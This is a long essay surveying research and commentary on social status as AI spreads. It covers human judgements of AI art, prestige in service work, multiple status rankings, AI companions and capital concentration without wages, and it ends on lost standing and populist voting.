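Without a label, people are poor judges of who made something. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The game buyers did worse, putting the chance that a human had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the humans' games.

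People are more likely to think a human made a picture when it is their favourite. Respondents thought this of their favourite 77% of the time, while other people thought it of the same pictures only 55% of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% picked an AI-made favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a human had made it. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether liking a picture leads people to think a human made it or the reverse. Either way, a host who passes off a beautiful AI picture as a painter's work will often be believed.

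Sellers are responding to the demand for proof of human work. According to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*, clothing, cookware and beauty brands now advertise that humans made their content, and Pinterest lets users filter out AI images in some categories. But interest in labels may already be falling. In a survey by the consultancy Baringa, 57% of US consumers wanted visible labels showing how much AI content contained, down from 69% in 2024.

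A few false claims can devalue a "human-made" label, just as a few cheats can devalue a top score in an online test. The more buyers will pay for human work, the more sellers can earn by falsely labelling their goods. Inspectors can visit a pottery, but they cannot easily check how a novelist wrote a book at home. People seeking status may therefore prefer services that others can watch a human perform, such as live music or table service, to finished objects that a machine might have made.

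### Who gets the status

When a rich family hires a butler, onlookers may think more highly of the family without thinking more highly of the butler. Veblen described servants in livery as consuming on their employer's behalf. Their expensive uniforms and spacious quarters displayed the master's wealth. In his view, a servant who did nothing useful brought the master even more honour, because keeping such a servant showed that the master had no need of useful work.

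By contrast, diners compete for tables at a famous chef's restaurant and boast about getting one, so their status depends on the chef's. The chef can turn any of them away and still fill the restaurant. A worker's prestige depends a good deal on whether the worker or the buyer is easier to replace. A cook has prestige when buyers want that particular person's cooking. But a buyer who only wants a human to carry the plates can hire almost anyone, and being human earns little admiration because everyone else is human too.

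Imas reassures people who worry about lacking artistic talent that a maker doesn't need to be Picasso and only has to make a product feel as if someone made it for someone. That may be enough for a job, but it is a weak basis for status. Teachers and therapists are better placed to earn status than waiters, because their pupils and clients come to know them and would be reluctant to replace them. This esteem is real, though it may not extend far beyond the people they help.

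Serving powerful people can itself confer status. Veblen noted that lowly work becomes honourable when the person served ranks high enough, and gave the Queen's ladies-in-waiting as an example. Part of the honour comes from being close to someone who can grant favours, and servants lose that part when they lose the post. There are also few such posts, and if every rich household kept a large staff, belonging to one would not impress anyone.

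Makers may also think less of their own work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 81% of designers were at least moderately proud of their games. After watching the AI design one, they made games that buyers rated as more creative and more polished, but their pride fell by 0.14 standard deviations. They also offered less money to have their games displayed on a public website. Both drops were small and only just statistically significant.

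Servants could demand more respect if they didn't need the job. In the Naples thought experiment, everyone owns a machine that supplies all their material needs, so a footman can leave an employer who treats him badly. If only the rich own such machines, many people will need wages to live, and much of their deference to employers will come from dependence, as a tenant's deference to a landlord does.

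## Whether many separate rankings can give everyone standing

Few people can become famous chefs, but one of the others might still be the best baker in a village. If people keep inventing activities, there could eventually be enough top places for nearly everyone. *Class, Flatus, Parties* (Farrell, 2006) quotes a version of this argument by Will Wilkinson of the Cato Institute. Wilkinson accepts that each ranking has a fixed number of places, but sees no limit to the number of rankings. Every hobby, church and musical genre adds one, and so does new technology, such as the bicycle, which made triathlons possible.

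In *The Economics of Status*, Friedman denies that status is zero-sum. As a Harvard undergraduate, he noticed that the students who loved drama thought they were the most important people there and that everyone else was their audience. The students who loved politics thought the same about themselves. A nurse with a modest position at work can also be a king in the Society for Creative Anachronism, a medieval re-enactment club, without any doctor losing status.

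Friedman describes how people see themselves, but status is the esteem of others. The politicians did not have to share the drama students' high opinion of themselves. Many rankings can probably do more for people's self-esteem than for the admiration they receive.

### Self-esteem and comparison

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks why another person's success should hurt anyone's self-esteem. He answers that people can tell how good they are at something only by comparing themselves with others. He imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else sinks one. The man thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a star professional, comes along. He also imagines a mathematician who sometimes proves a nice theorem, then meets a group of people who immediately settle each of his conjectures with elegant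 proofs. Mathematicians who work with AI in 2026 are in much the same position, with AI in place of the group.

Nozick argues that making everyone more able would not help. Leon Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would reach the level of Aristotle or Goethe. Nozick replies that people would take no more pride in this than they do in having hands that can grasp things, because self-esteem depends on what sets a person apart. If a society made incomes equal, people would compare looks or intelligence instead. With fewer differences to compare, more people would do badly on all of them.

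Nozick therefore favours a society with many valued qualities and no common view of which matter most. Everyone could then care most about what they do well and see themselves as near the top. He doubts a government could arrange this. If it campaigned to make some quality matter less, people would start to judge one another by how much they contributed to the campaign.

The philosopher Andrew Mason disputed Nozick's premise in 1990. According to *The Problem of Self-Esteem* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), Mason pointed out that a boat-builder can check whether a boat floats without looking at anyone else's. He also argued that a golfer who will never match Tiger Woods, for example, can take pride in doing their best. Nozick had anticipated this second point. He thought that praising people for making the most of limited talent only ranks them on another scale, the share of their potential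 they have fulfilled. Mason answered that comparing performances cannot measure that share, since the better performer may have started with more talent.

Mason seems right that some self-esteem does not depend on comparison. A chess player can notice that she now sees tactics she missed last year, however well an engine plays. Nozick allowed an exception for the most important things, and thought it bizarre to want to be the holiest person alive instead of as holy as possible. But these sources of pride don't necessarily bring status, since building a boat that floats won't impress people who can all do the same.

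### How many rankings it would take

Suppose people need to be in the top tenth of at least one ranking to feel that they have some standing. The chance of missing the top tenth of one ranking is 0.9. If there are k independent rankings, the chance of missing it in all of them is 0.9^k, so the chance of succeeding somewhere is

1 − 0.9^k.

This comes to 65% for 10 rankings and 90% for 22.

"Independent" means that doing well in one ranking doesn't make a person more or less likely to do well in another. In practice, health, free time and general intelligence help with many activities. The last column of the table shows the results if scores follow a bell curve and every pair of rankings has a correlation of 0.5.

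| Number of rankings | In the top tenth of at least one, if independent | If correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 22 | 90% | 53% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |

When rankings are correlated, the same people take more of the top places, though the number of top places stays the same. A correlation of 0.5 is probably too high for activities as different as chess, baking and running, so the real figures may lie between the two columns.

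A bigger problem is that the formula ranks everyone in every activity, and nobody has time to practise 22 skills seriously. If each person takes up one activity and compares themselves only with others who do it, a tenth of people will be in the top tenth, however many activities there are. The formula produces extra winners only because it counts people who aren't competing. Friedman's nurse outranks the doctors at being a medieval king, but the doctors have never tried to become one. The nurse gains status from this only if the doctors are impressed.

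More rankings also mean more ways to do badly. With 22 independent rankings, a person has a 90% chance of being in the bottom tenth of at least one. *Envy*, which criticises attempts to cure envy by equalising money, assumes that people resent being badly off in any respect as bitterly as having less money. If so, the extra rankings would do as much harm as good. Nozick's solution avoids this only if people can stop caring about rankings where they do badly, which is easier with Scrabble than with looks or income.

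### Smaller groups

Coming first gets harder as a group grows. A group needs about 2.3 independent rankings per member for 90% of its members to come first in at least one. That is about 115 rankings for a band of 50 people and 2,300 for a town of 1,000.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dunbar's Function*, argues that people now live in communities too large for their minds. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared brain size and group size in other primates and calculated that a natural human group has about 150 members. Yudkowsky thinks that number is more or less bogus if taken literally, and says a typical hunter-gatherer band has 30 to 50. In a community that small, he says, it would be easier to be the best at something important. Today the media constantly show people others who are far richer or more attractive, as if such people made up a large part of the world, although hardly anyone will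 ever meet Bill Gates.

Yudkowsky doubts that inventing new activities is a good substitute for excelling at existing ones. Being the best at Go means something because many people know and play it, whereas being the best at playing tennis with a football is easier but feels artificial. He calls a speciality natural if it would arise even if there weren't too many people competing to enter the field. Newton could specialise in physics, but a modern physicist has to choose a branch because nobody can master the whole subject. Yudkowsky thinks there are far more than 50 natural specialities but far fewer than six billion, the number of people then alive.

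He expects the number to grow as people learn more. AI could reduce it, since many specialities exist only because one human mind cannot hold all the knowledge a task requires. If machines hold that knowledge, people may have fewer specialities that feel important and more that resemble tennis with a football.

People can also choose a smaller group within the existing world. In *Choosing the Right Pond*, Frank treats a high rank among colleagues as something people buy. In *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*, Henderson describes a worker who contributes $500,000 a year to a firm. Rival firms should bid the worker's salary up to that amount, but Frank argues that top workers accept less because they enjoy outranking their colleagues. The firm can then persuade its lowest-ranked workers to stay by paying them a little more than they contribute.

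Narrow pay gaps may have other causes, such as employers' difficulty in measuring each worker's contribution. But if Frank is right, workers who care a lot about rank get it, those who care less get extra money, and both groups prefer this to the alternative. The arrangement still leaves half the workers in the bottom half, and it works only if the extra money is worth enough to them to make up for their low rank. If AI made goods so cheap that people had little use for another $10,000, firms might find it harder to fill the lower-ranked positions.

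### Evidence from classrooms

The best evidence that local rank matters comes from schools. FFT Education Datalab's *The effect of rank position at primary school on secondary school outcomes* (2020) gives the example of two pupils with the same scores in national tests at the end of primary school, one at the top of her class and the other in the middle of a stronger class. The first is more likely to do well in secondary school.

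*Top of the Class* (Murphy and Weinhardt, 2020) measured this effect using records of all pupils in English schools. It compared children with similar attainment who had different ranks because scores were distributed differently in their classes, then followed them to secondary school, where they had new classmates and teachers who didn't know their earlier rank. A one-standard-deviation rise in primary-school rank raised test scores at 14 and 16 by about 0.08 standard deviations, comparable to the effect of a teacher one standard deviation better than average.

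Rank also affected pupils' confidence and the subjects they chose later, with especially large effects for boys. Murphy and Weinhardt tested whether this was because pupils had learned which subjects they were good at, but found stronger evidence for a change in traits such as confidence. In *Class Rank and Long-Run Outcomes*, Denning, Murphy and Weinhardt (2020) found that among Texan third-grade pupils with the same achievement, those who ranked higher were more likely to finish college and earned more 19 years later.

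These studies support the idea that people judge themselves against those around them, but they don't show that dividing people into more groups helps on average. *Beyond Test Scores* (2025), another British study, found that rising four places in a year group of about 40 raised scores in the 11-plus exam by roughly 6% of a standard deviation. A gain in rank had about the same effect at the bottom as at the top. The average rank in any class is in the middle, so rearranging pupils into different classes would help some about as much as it hurt others.

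More subjects could still help if pupils work harder at those in which they rank well, and Murphy and Weinhardt's results on subject choice suggest that they do. That is close to what Nozick had in mind. But the outcomes measured were mainly test scores, choices and earnings, not the esteem of other children. The 11-plus also decided who could go to selective grammar schools, so children who ranked high in a small group still had to compete in a much larger one, though with a better chance.

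### Activities have ranks too

Farrell's main objection to Wilkinson is that activities are themselves ranked. A despised office worker doesn't escape low status by becoming a level-75 elf in an online game, because nobody at the office admires that achievement. World-class footballers get invited to parties even by people who don't play football, but world-class Scrabble players get little respect from people who don't play Scrabble.

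Farrell's readers gave counterexamples. A mathematician wrote that people in his field know outsiders think they are half crazy, but still consider themselves the elite. Another reader asked how anyone would rank David Beckham against the Pope. Farrell agreed that people disagree about which activities matter more, but still held that separate rankings can make everyone happy only if they are unconnected. He added that the order in which activities are ranked is fairly arbitrary and varies between countries. For example, he believed skill at online games brought more prestige in South Korea.

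If the order can vary between countries, it can also change over time. Professional jobs probably rank high partly because they bring money and influence. If AI takes over those jobs, people may admire skill at hobbies more, and the office worker would lose less standing by being good only at a game.

A ranking also needs an audience. PopMatters' *Against the case against zero-sum positionality* points out that people cannot decide by themselves which skills count. Someone who knows everything about Bob Dylan's albums may be at the top of a ranking that nobody else has noticed. A Go player among Farrell's readers wrote that the United States had about 10,000 active players, but that if only five turned up at a club, they might all be too far apart in strength for a sensible game.

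Attention is also limited. Suppose each person can seriously follow and admire fifty others. On average, each person then has fifty admirers, however many rankings there are. New activities can spread this attention more evenly, but only if people give less of it to celebrities and more to their neighbours.

Wilkinson advises people who dislike the rat race to stop competing. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replied in Cato Unbound's *One More Round on Conspicuous Consumption* (2009) that quitting is a collective action problem, because someone who stops while friends and colleagues carry on may lose their respect. Anderson thinks narrower income gaps would help, because people would find it harder to distinguish themselves by spending and turn to more worthwhile pursuits. Hopkins and Kornienko's rank model instead predicts that narrower gaps would lead people on lower incomes to spend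 more.

Many people also never get to enter the contests that would suit them. Mason observed that economic necessity forces people into jobs that do not fit their talents, and that some skills have no market value. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that Nozick's society of many niches is therefore more likely once people no longer have to work for a living. This argument assumes people without jobs would have enough money to take part.

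### How new rankings arise

*Polycentric status contests* (Tarko, 2026) gives economic reasons for optimism. Some positional contests do more harm than others, and Tarko models how the supply of positional goods responds to their price. The model predicts that markets will split the worst contests into competing hierarchies, eliminate some positional goods, and turn the most damaging contests into competitions for prestige that benefit other people. Governments, by contrast, often try to prop up a single hierarchy.

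Splitting a contest can reduce waste. In Tullock's contest model, ten people competing for a prize worth 100 spend a total of 90. If they split into five pairs, and each pair competes for a prize worth 20, the total falls to 50. But this works only if people value the five smaller prizes as much in total as the original one, and new contests such as Freestyle chess tend to start with much less prestige.

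Some hierarchies also stay dominant without government help. People often admire whoever others already admire, so an established contest keeps its audience even when a newcomer offers something just as good. Some positional goods are also worth having for reasons other than status, as Chris Bertram argued in reply to Farrell's essay, using the example of houses in places of great natural beauty. A family that loses such a house to a richer buyer still loses the view, even if its members become champions at something else.

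New contests can also be worse than those they replace. In *Some Status Games Are Worth Playing*, Henderson discusses a paper by the economist Roger Congleton on how status contests affect outsiders. Henderson would rather see ambitious people compete over cars and handbags than over policing other people's thoughts. Competing to denounce people harms those denounced, which is worse than wasting one's own money on a handbag.

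### AI systems as rivals

So far all the competitors and admirers have been human. In *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* (January 2025), Matthew Barnett gives two reasons to doubt that this will last. One is that AIs could become people's friends, partners and social rivals. He suspects that most people would be confused to learn that their closest friend had always been a robot, but would not stop caring about the friend. He expects developers to train AIs to be more patient, funny and empathetic than humans, and thinks AIs could make up most of people's social connections.

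Barnett's other reason is that people will upgrade their own minds. They might upload themselves to computers, make copies and add new mental abilities. He says it would be odd if beings so different from today's humans spent their time competing for status with people who had stayed biological.

One reader thought AIs would win human status contests so easily that nobody would call them competitions, like an NBA all-star team playing against toddlers. Others expect people to bar AIs from these contests. That works where a contest has rules and a referee, but nobody enforces such rules when guests at a dinner party compete to be the most charming. If AIs are always the most charming, people may stop admiring charm in one another, or they may judge human guests separately from AIs, as they do with chess players.

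One suggested remedy is to sort minds by computing power, as boxing sorts fighters by weight. But smaller minds could copy ideas that larger ones discovered, as chess players memorise openings found by engines.

Barnett's point about friendship doesn't depend on whether AIs win or lose. People can love a friend without feeling outranked, though the robot arm experiment suggests that they may judge themselves against a machine that does the same task for the same prize. His argument about upgraded minds is harder to assess because no such upgrade has happened. Upgrading could itself become a positional arms race, since, as one reader remarked, people often want intelligence partly to compete for status.

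### AI systems as admirers and inferiors

AI systems could also relieve the shortage of attention. A person can follow only a few others closely, but a company could supply everyone with as many artificial admirers as they wanted. Another reader of Barnett's essay notes that people already enjoy feeling like winners when they beat computer opponents, which requires no human to lose.

Esteem from an AI system built to give it may not be worth much. A performer learns nothing from the applause of an admirer who would have applauded anything. Developers could train an AI friend to seem more independent, but one of Barnett's critics argues that it would then be acting independent to please its user. People might still find such a friend comforting, which can matter a great deal to someone who is lonely.

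An AI's praise would mean more if the AI applied a consistent standard and sometimes withheld praise. A chess engine's evaluation of a move is informative because it doesn't depend on who played the move. But getting a good evaluation is closer to Mason's boat floating than to being admired. If AIs developed their own preferences and respected only some people, their respect might count as esteem, but it would again be scarce. And if everyone had a devoted artificial admirer, having one wouldn't set anyone apart.

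Other forum writers have suggested, partly as a joke, that people could build artificial beings with no moral worth to fill the lowest ranks, so that every human would rank high. They reason that people compare themselves with their own social circle and readily treat even inanimate objects as people.

Nozick's observation about animals is a serious difficulty for this proposal. The fact that animals can't speak doesn't make people proud that they can, and having machines do the dullest jobs doesn't make factory workers feel promoted. Artificial inferiors would have to seem human enough for people to compare themselves with them. The more human they seemed, the harder it would be to be sure they didn't suffer from being treated as inferiors.

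People would also keep comparing themselves with each other. Two neighbours who each outranked a hundred artificial servants might still want to know which of them ranked higher, and could decide it by who owned more servants.

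## Wealth and ownership when skill no longer earns income

Most households today live mainly on wages, so someone who develops a rare and useful skill usually gains income as well as reputation. If machines take over well-paid work, income will depend mostly on what people already own, and a person could be richer than their neighbours by owning more machines, without being good at anything. People would then need existing wealth to buy the house on the best street, because learning a trade would no longer help them afford it.

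### Why talent can still beat money

In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...* (2025), Scott Alexander replies to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge that sets out this possibility. The No Set Gauge blogger starts by observing that money is surprisingly bad at buying top talent. Rich people who know little engineering can't easily tell who is good at it. The best engineers are scarce, and many care more about their own projects than about a higher salary. Talented people without money can therefore bargain with the rich, and sometimes beat them. For example, the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, flew before the far better funded Samuel Langley.

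AI that can do any job would remove these obstacles. Once one copy has performed well, anyone with enough computers can run a thousand more. An investor could start hundreds of companies without looking for founders.

The blogger expects AI to narrow or close nearly all the usual ways of rising from nothing, such as founding a company, making a discovery or writing an influential book. Politics may be affected least, because voters probably want a human and politicians write the rules. Most people's rank would then depend on what their family owned or did before the change. The blogger suggests that a family might owe its importance to an uncle who worked at OpenAI, much as feudal families owed theirs to an ancestor's part in a famous battle.

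Readers objected that large companies with more money and more experts than their rivals still lose to newcomers, and that new technology has often brought down ruling classes that seemed permanent. They also argued that people without capital could still become famous in sport or entertainment. Chess supports this last point, but too few people make a living from it for it to replace ordinary careers as a way to move up in society.

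### When capital no longer needs workers

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach a similar conclusion through economics. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that large fortunes tend to outgrow small ones because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds little. As owners accumulate tools, each tool earns less, and wages rise because each worker has more tools to use. This limits how far owners can pull ahead of workers.

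When owners add tools without adding workers to use them, each extra tool earns less. Robots that can use the tools would remove this limit. Owners could add robots as easily as tools, so their returns need not fall. Capital's share of income in developed countries has historically varied between 20% and 40%, and Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100%.

Trammell and Patel assume that machines will be able to do every kind of work, or provide a close substitute, and that capital will be plentiful. Some people may still have jobs, even well-paid ones, provided buyers don't move most of their spending to human services. They take no position on when this might happen.

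Capital is already distributed much less equally than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and American wealth scores 0.75. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares in public companies, while the poorer half own 1%. Much of what poorer families own is their home, which contributes nothing to making computers or robots.

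Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

### Two families, with and without wages

Suppose one family, the Hills, owns $1 million and another, the Lakes, owns $100,000. Each family earns $100,000 a year in wages, and capital returns 5%. Then wages disappear, and faster growth raises the return to 20%. The table ignores taxes and assumes that neither family pays for the basic income in the last row.

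| | The Hills' income | The Lakes' income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and 5% returns | $150,000 | $105,000 | 1.4 |
| 20% returns only | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10 |
| 20% returns and a basic income of $60,000 | $260,000 | $80,000 | 3.3 |

Equal wages make most of the difference in wealth hard to see, and over time they also reduce it. If each family spends $60,000 a year and invests the rest, both add $40,000 a year from wages to their investments, and after 20 years the Hills are only 2.5 times as rich as the Lakes. If one of the Lakes gets a job that pays an extra $100,000 a year and the family invests all of it, the Lakes become richer than the Hills in the thirteenth year.

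Without wages, no such job exists. If both families live on the basic income and reinvest their returns, the Hills stay ten times as rich as the Lakes forever. If the Lakes spent only $40,000 a year and invested the other $20,000, while the Hills kept spending all of their basic income, the ratio would fall towards five but never reach it. The Lakes could overtake the Hills only if the Hills spent their returns or invested badly.

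The Hills may also get better investments. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and small savers can't buy shares in most of them. If the Hills earned 22% a year and the Lakes 20%, the ratio between their fortunes would double in about 42 years.

The children's rank would then depend on how much their parents owned, how many children shared it, and how much of it the parents passed on. Some heirs have always squandered fortunes, but a talented grandchild could earn a new one. Trammell and Patel expect families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital, because a family could no longer earn back what one generation squandered.

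Alexander mentions that dividing estates among heirs has long worked against the concentration of wealth. If a tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter of the fortune, and they each have four children and do the same, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. He doubts this would matter much, because some rich families would have few children.

When people are born could affect their wealth as much as who their parents are. Alexander imagines investments growing a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who had invested half of a $50,000 basic income would then have $25 million, and people born centuries later would start far behind anyone who had been alive at the time.

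### Competing through investment

In the Forethought essay on human labour, Trammell points out that the rich compete through productive assets that other people find impressive, such as sports teams, newspapers and famous hotels, as well as through the more familiar yachts and parties. He thinks Elon Musk founded SpaceX and Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin partly in this spirit. In its purest form, the competition is over who ranks higher on the list of the world's richest people.

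Trammell argues that people who compete by accumulating wealth will end up with most of it. Suppose two equally rich people each earn 20% a year. One spends half of their returns on entertaining, and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the investor is more than 77 times as rich and owns nearly 99% of their combined wealth, even though neither person's preferences have changed. Trammell says that if machines can build more machines without human help, two such investors trying to outdo each other could in principle be enough to push capital's share of all income towards 100%.

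Competition for a place on the rich list has no natural end. Rank depends on how much other people have, so no fortune is large enough while a rival is still adding to theirs, even though extra houses eventually stop being useful to a host who can attend only one party at a time. Investing in a robot factory also leaves a competitor better able to continue, whereas money spent on a party is gone. In Tullock's contest model, rivals lose every dollar they spend, which limits their spending, but an investor keeps the dollar and gives up only what it could have bought.

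The contest might still end if one competitor got so far ahead that the others lost interest, or if a government taxed the wealth heavily. It might also do some good, since a rocket company is more useful to other people than a yacht. But if the winners never spent their wealth, more and more of the economy would consist of machines building machines to make them richer.

Wealth also depends on how much risk people take. If a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time, someone who repeatedly bets everything will almost certainly go broke, while someone who never bets will fall behind. The Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow fastest in the long run, gives a bet of 20% of one's wealth each time.

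Trammell and Patel show that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule eventually own almost everything. Anyone who starts far behind has to take bigger risks to catch up, and Trammell and Patel warn that they will probably go bust.

### Political favour as the way up

If neither work nor saving can change a person's rank, people may try to win over whoever hands out money and permits. One blogger who writes about a future "permanent underclass" uses China as a model. China's hukou system registers each household in its home district and restricts rural migrants' access to schooling and health care in cities. A separate programme, dibao, pays poor households a small income.

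In the blogger's account, working harder in a factory doesn't get a migrant out of the rural category. Family and political connections, known as guanxi, are most people's main route to the few good urban jobs. Communist Party members earn roughly 10–25% more than comparable non-members. There isn't enough money to give dibao to everyone who might qualify, so village officials decide who receives it, partly on political and moral grounds.

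Deference to such an official comes from dominance, not prestige. The comparison with basic income is weak in one respect, because dibao officials have power through their ability to refuse applicants, and they could not refuse anyone a payment that went automatically to every citizen. Officials could still control housing in the best districts or places at the best schools, and competition for their favour would be zero-sum because the number of homes and school places is fixed.

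Party members' higher pay is also uncertain evidence, because the Party may recruit people who would have done well anyway. China's factories need migrant workers, which gives the government a reason to keep them reasonably content. A state that got its revenue from machines would have less reason to keep its workers content.

### Owners who still need customers

Owners who need customers might have a selfish reason to share their wealth. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which the owners of modern technology are oligarchs who also control policy. Each oligarch sells one product. Consumers buy products in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. Modern production is cheap but requires skilled staff, whom AI can replace.

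When the oligarchs adopt AI, skilled wages disappear and every worker earns the same basic wage. Workers are no longer ranked by skill, and the only difference left is between workers and owners.

Suppose the basic wage is 10, and each product sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Everyone buys the first ten products, and the owner of the thirteenth has no customers. A 46% tax on profits, shared out equally as a basic income, would let everyone afford thirteen. The owner of the thirteenth product would keep 0.27 on each sale after tax, instead of making nothing. But a bread producer, who already sold to everyone, would make only 0.27 per sale, down from 0.50.

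The outcome depends on how the oligarchs settle their differences:

- If one oligarch decides, that person typically chooses AI with just enough basic income for people to afford the product. If the state can't collect that much tax, the oligarch may prefer to block AI and keep the skilled middle class as customers.
- If oligarchs buy influence and can also set the tax, the producers of necessities outbid the rest. They get AI with no redistribution at all.
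- If high taxes would follow AI anyway, for instance because of popular pressure, the producers of necessities pay to block it.

Saint-Paul also considers owners who value staying in business for its own sake. Makers of more sophisticated products would then pay more to block AI, because their companies would close without a middle class. He leaves open why owners might feel this way, but the status of running a well-known company would be one reason.

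In this model, workers still earn something from unskilled labour, and owners get rich only by selling to them. In the future Trammell and Patel describe, owners could trade with one another and have robots make whatever they wanted, so they would have no commercial reason to keep anyone else solvent.

### Taxing wealth

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital steeply, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They think democracies would find this easier than they do today because governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work. Voters would also have less sympathy for the rich, since people consider inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, less just than inequality from work.

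They particularly favour taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones. People had meant to spend about half of the money they leave behind but didn't live long enough to, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on wealth.

The main difficulty with taxing capital is that owners can move it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its taxes, so the investor sends all new investment to the other. With a 5% annual return, the low-tax country would take more than eight years to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other, but with a 100% return it would take less than a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax would need international agreement, which would be harder to reach because a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the rest combined.

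The No Set Gauge blogger is pessimistic because the large reductions in inequality in the past came from war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Alexander is more hopeful. He thinks voters who tolerate great fortunes for the sake of economic growth might feel differently about immortal, unemployed plutocrats, and he considers heavy taxes fairly likely.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that voters would redistribute a great deal if they kept control, and that even a very small tax in such a rich world would keep everyone in comfort. But he doubts that voters would keep control or that humans would keep owning most capital. If AIs could own property, they would be the best investors and would gradually come to own nearly everything. Rankings of human wealth would then cover only a shrinking part of the economy. The forum essay *on owning galaxies* likewise calls it a failure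 of imagination to expect property rights to survive such a change.

A tax that saved the Lakes from poverty would still leave the Hills richer unless it took the whole difference. A tax on inheritances would do more to let families change places, because the Hills' children would start closer to the Lakes'.

### Whether people would admire the owners

Extra wealth might stop mattering to people who already have plenty. In the Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander teases well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about joining a permanent underclass. He points out that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so their worst case might be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. It would hardly be worth spending their lives working to get a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's.

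He is probably right about comfort. But money might one day buy extra years of life or a brain capable of greater happiness, and these could still be worth having long after a person had enough houses. The biggest moon is also a positional good, so making every moon larger wouldn't let more people own the biggest one.

Living far from the very rich might help more. In his earlier essay, Alexander notes that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, so most people on a distant colony might never meet anyone much richer than themselves. That would help if they compared themselves only with their neighbours, but less if they kept seeing the very rich in the media.

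Alexander advises doing something that future generations will honour. According to Christian tradition, Saint Veronica gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion. People have since painted her and named churches after her, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. But many people must have done similar kindnesses that nobody recorded, so her fame is little guide to how often kindness brings lasting honour.

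If people ranked one another by the size of their donations, the owners of the largest fortunes could still come first, because large gifts require wealth. Donors would also fall behind in wealth, and over generations families who gave little away would own more of it. People would have to honour donors despite their smaller fortunes, which is possible if they care more about how much someone gives than how much they own.

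People may also come to admire wealth less. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that once people had solved the problem of scarcity, they would consider the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". British income per head has since grown more than fourfold, but newspapers still print lists of the rich, though Keynes might reply that scarcity hasn't ended yet.

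People who admire a self-made billionaire often take the fortune as evidence of intelligence or hard work. If AI advisers make all the investment decisions, a growing fortune is no longer evidence of its owner's skill. This should reduce admiration for heirs more than for founders who got rich before AI took over those decisions.

Evidence on how people regard inherited wealth is thin. People consider inequality from inheritance less just, but they can think a system is unfair and still admire those at the top of it. Hyunjin Koo, Paul Piff and Azim Shariff came closer to measuring esteem in a 2022 paper and found that Americans viewed people who had become rich more positively than people born rich. But their participants live in a society where many people still earn their money and an heir can look bad beside a founder. If nobody could earn a fortune, that comparison would gradually disappear.

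Veblen thought that inherited wealth could bring more esteem than earned wealth, because it showed that a family had been free from useful work for longer. People showed European aristocrats great deference for centuries without supposing that they had earned their land. Much of that deference came from tenants and servants who depended on them, so it is weaker evidence of admiration than it seems. A tenant can despise the heir who owns the building and still be polite to him. A tenant with a secure basic income and a choice of landlords would have less need to be polite.

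## From lost standing to political unrest

In a democracy, a tenant who hides his contempt for his landlord can still join a protest or vote for a party that promises to restore the standing of people like him. Researchers who link lost standing to political anger usually assume a process with four steps. A skill loses value, the people who have it feel that they have lost status, they blame someone, and then they either withdraw from public life or mobilise. The process can stop at any step. A translator might lose customers without feeling less respected, or feel less respected without blaming anyone.

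Most of the evidence concerns votes for far-right parties in Europe and the United States. Voting is peaceful, so this is weak evidence about riots or violence. Nearly all of it also comes from years when machines threatened factory and clerical workers more than professionals.

### Feeling lower in society

*The Politics of Social Status* (Gidron and Hall, 2017) uses an international survey in which people place themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and treats their answers as a measure of how much respect they think they get from others. In 2009 data from 15 European countries, people with medium-low perceived status had about an 11% chance of having voted for the populist right, compared with about 6% for people with medium-high status. The comparison holds occupation, education, income and employment constant. Gidron and Hall warn that it cannot establish causation, since disaffected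 voters may also rate themselves lower.

Gidron and Hall also found that in ten of twelve democracies, the felt status of men aged 30 to 65 without a college education was lower relative to the national average in about 2014 than in about 1990. They attribute this partly to the loss of secure, decently paid jobs for less skilled workers, and partly to a culture that now admires skill and enterprise more than hard work.

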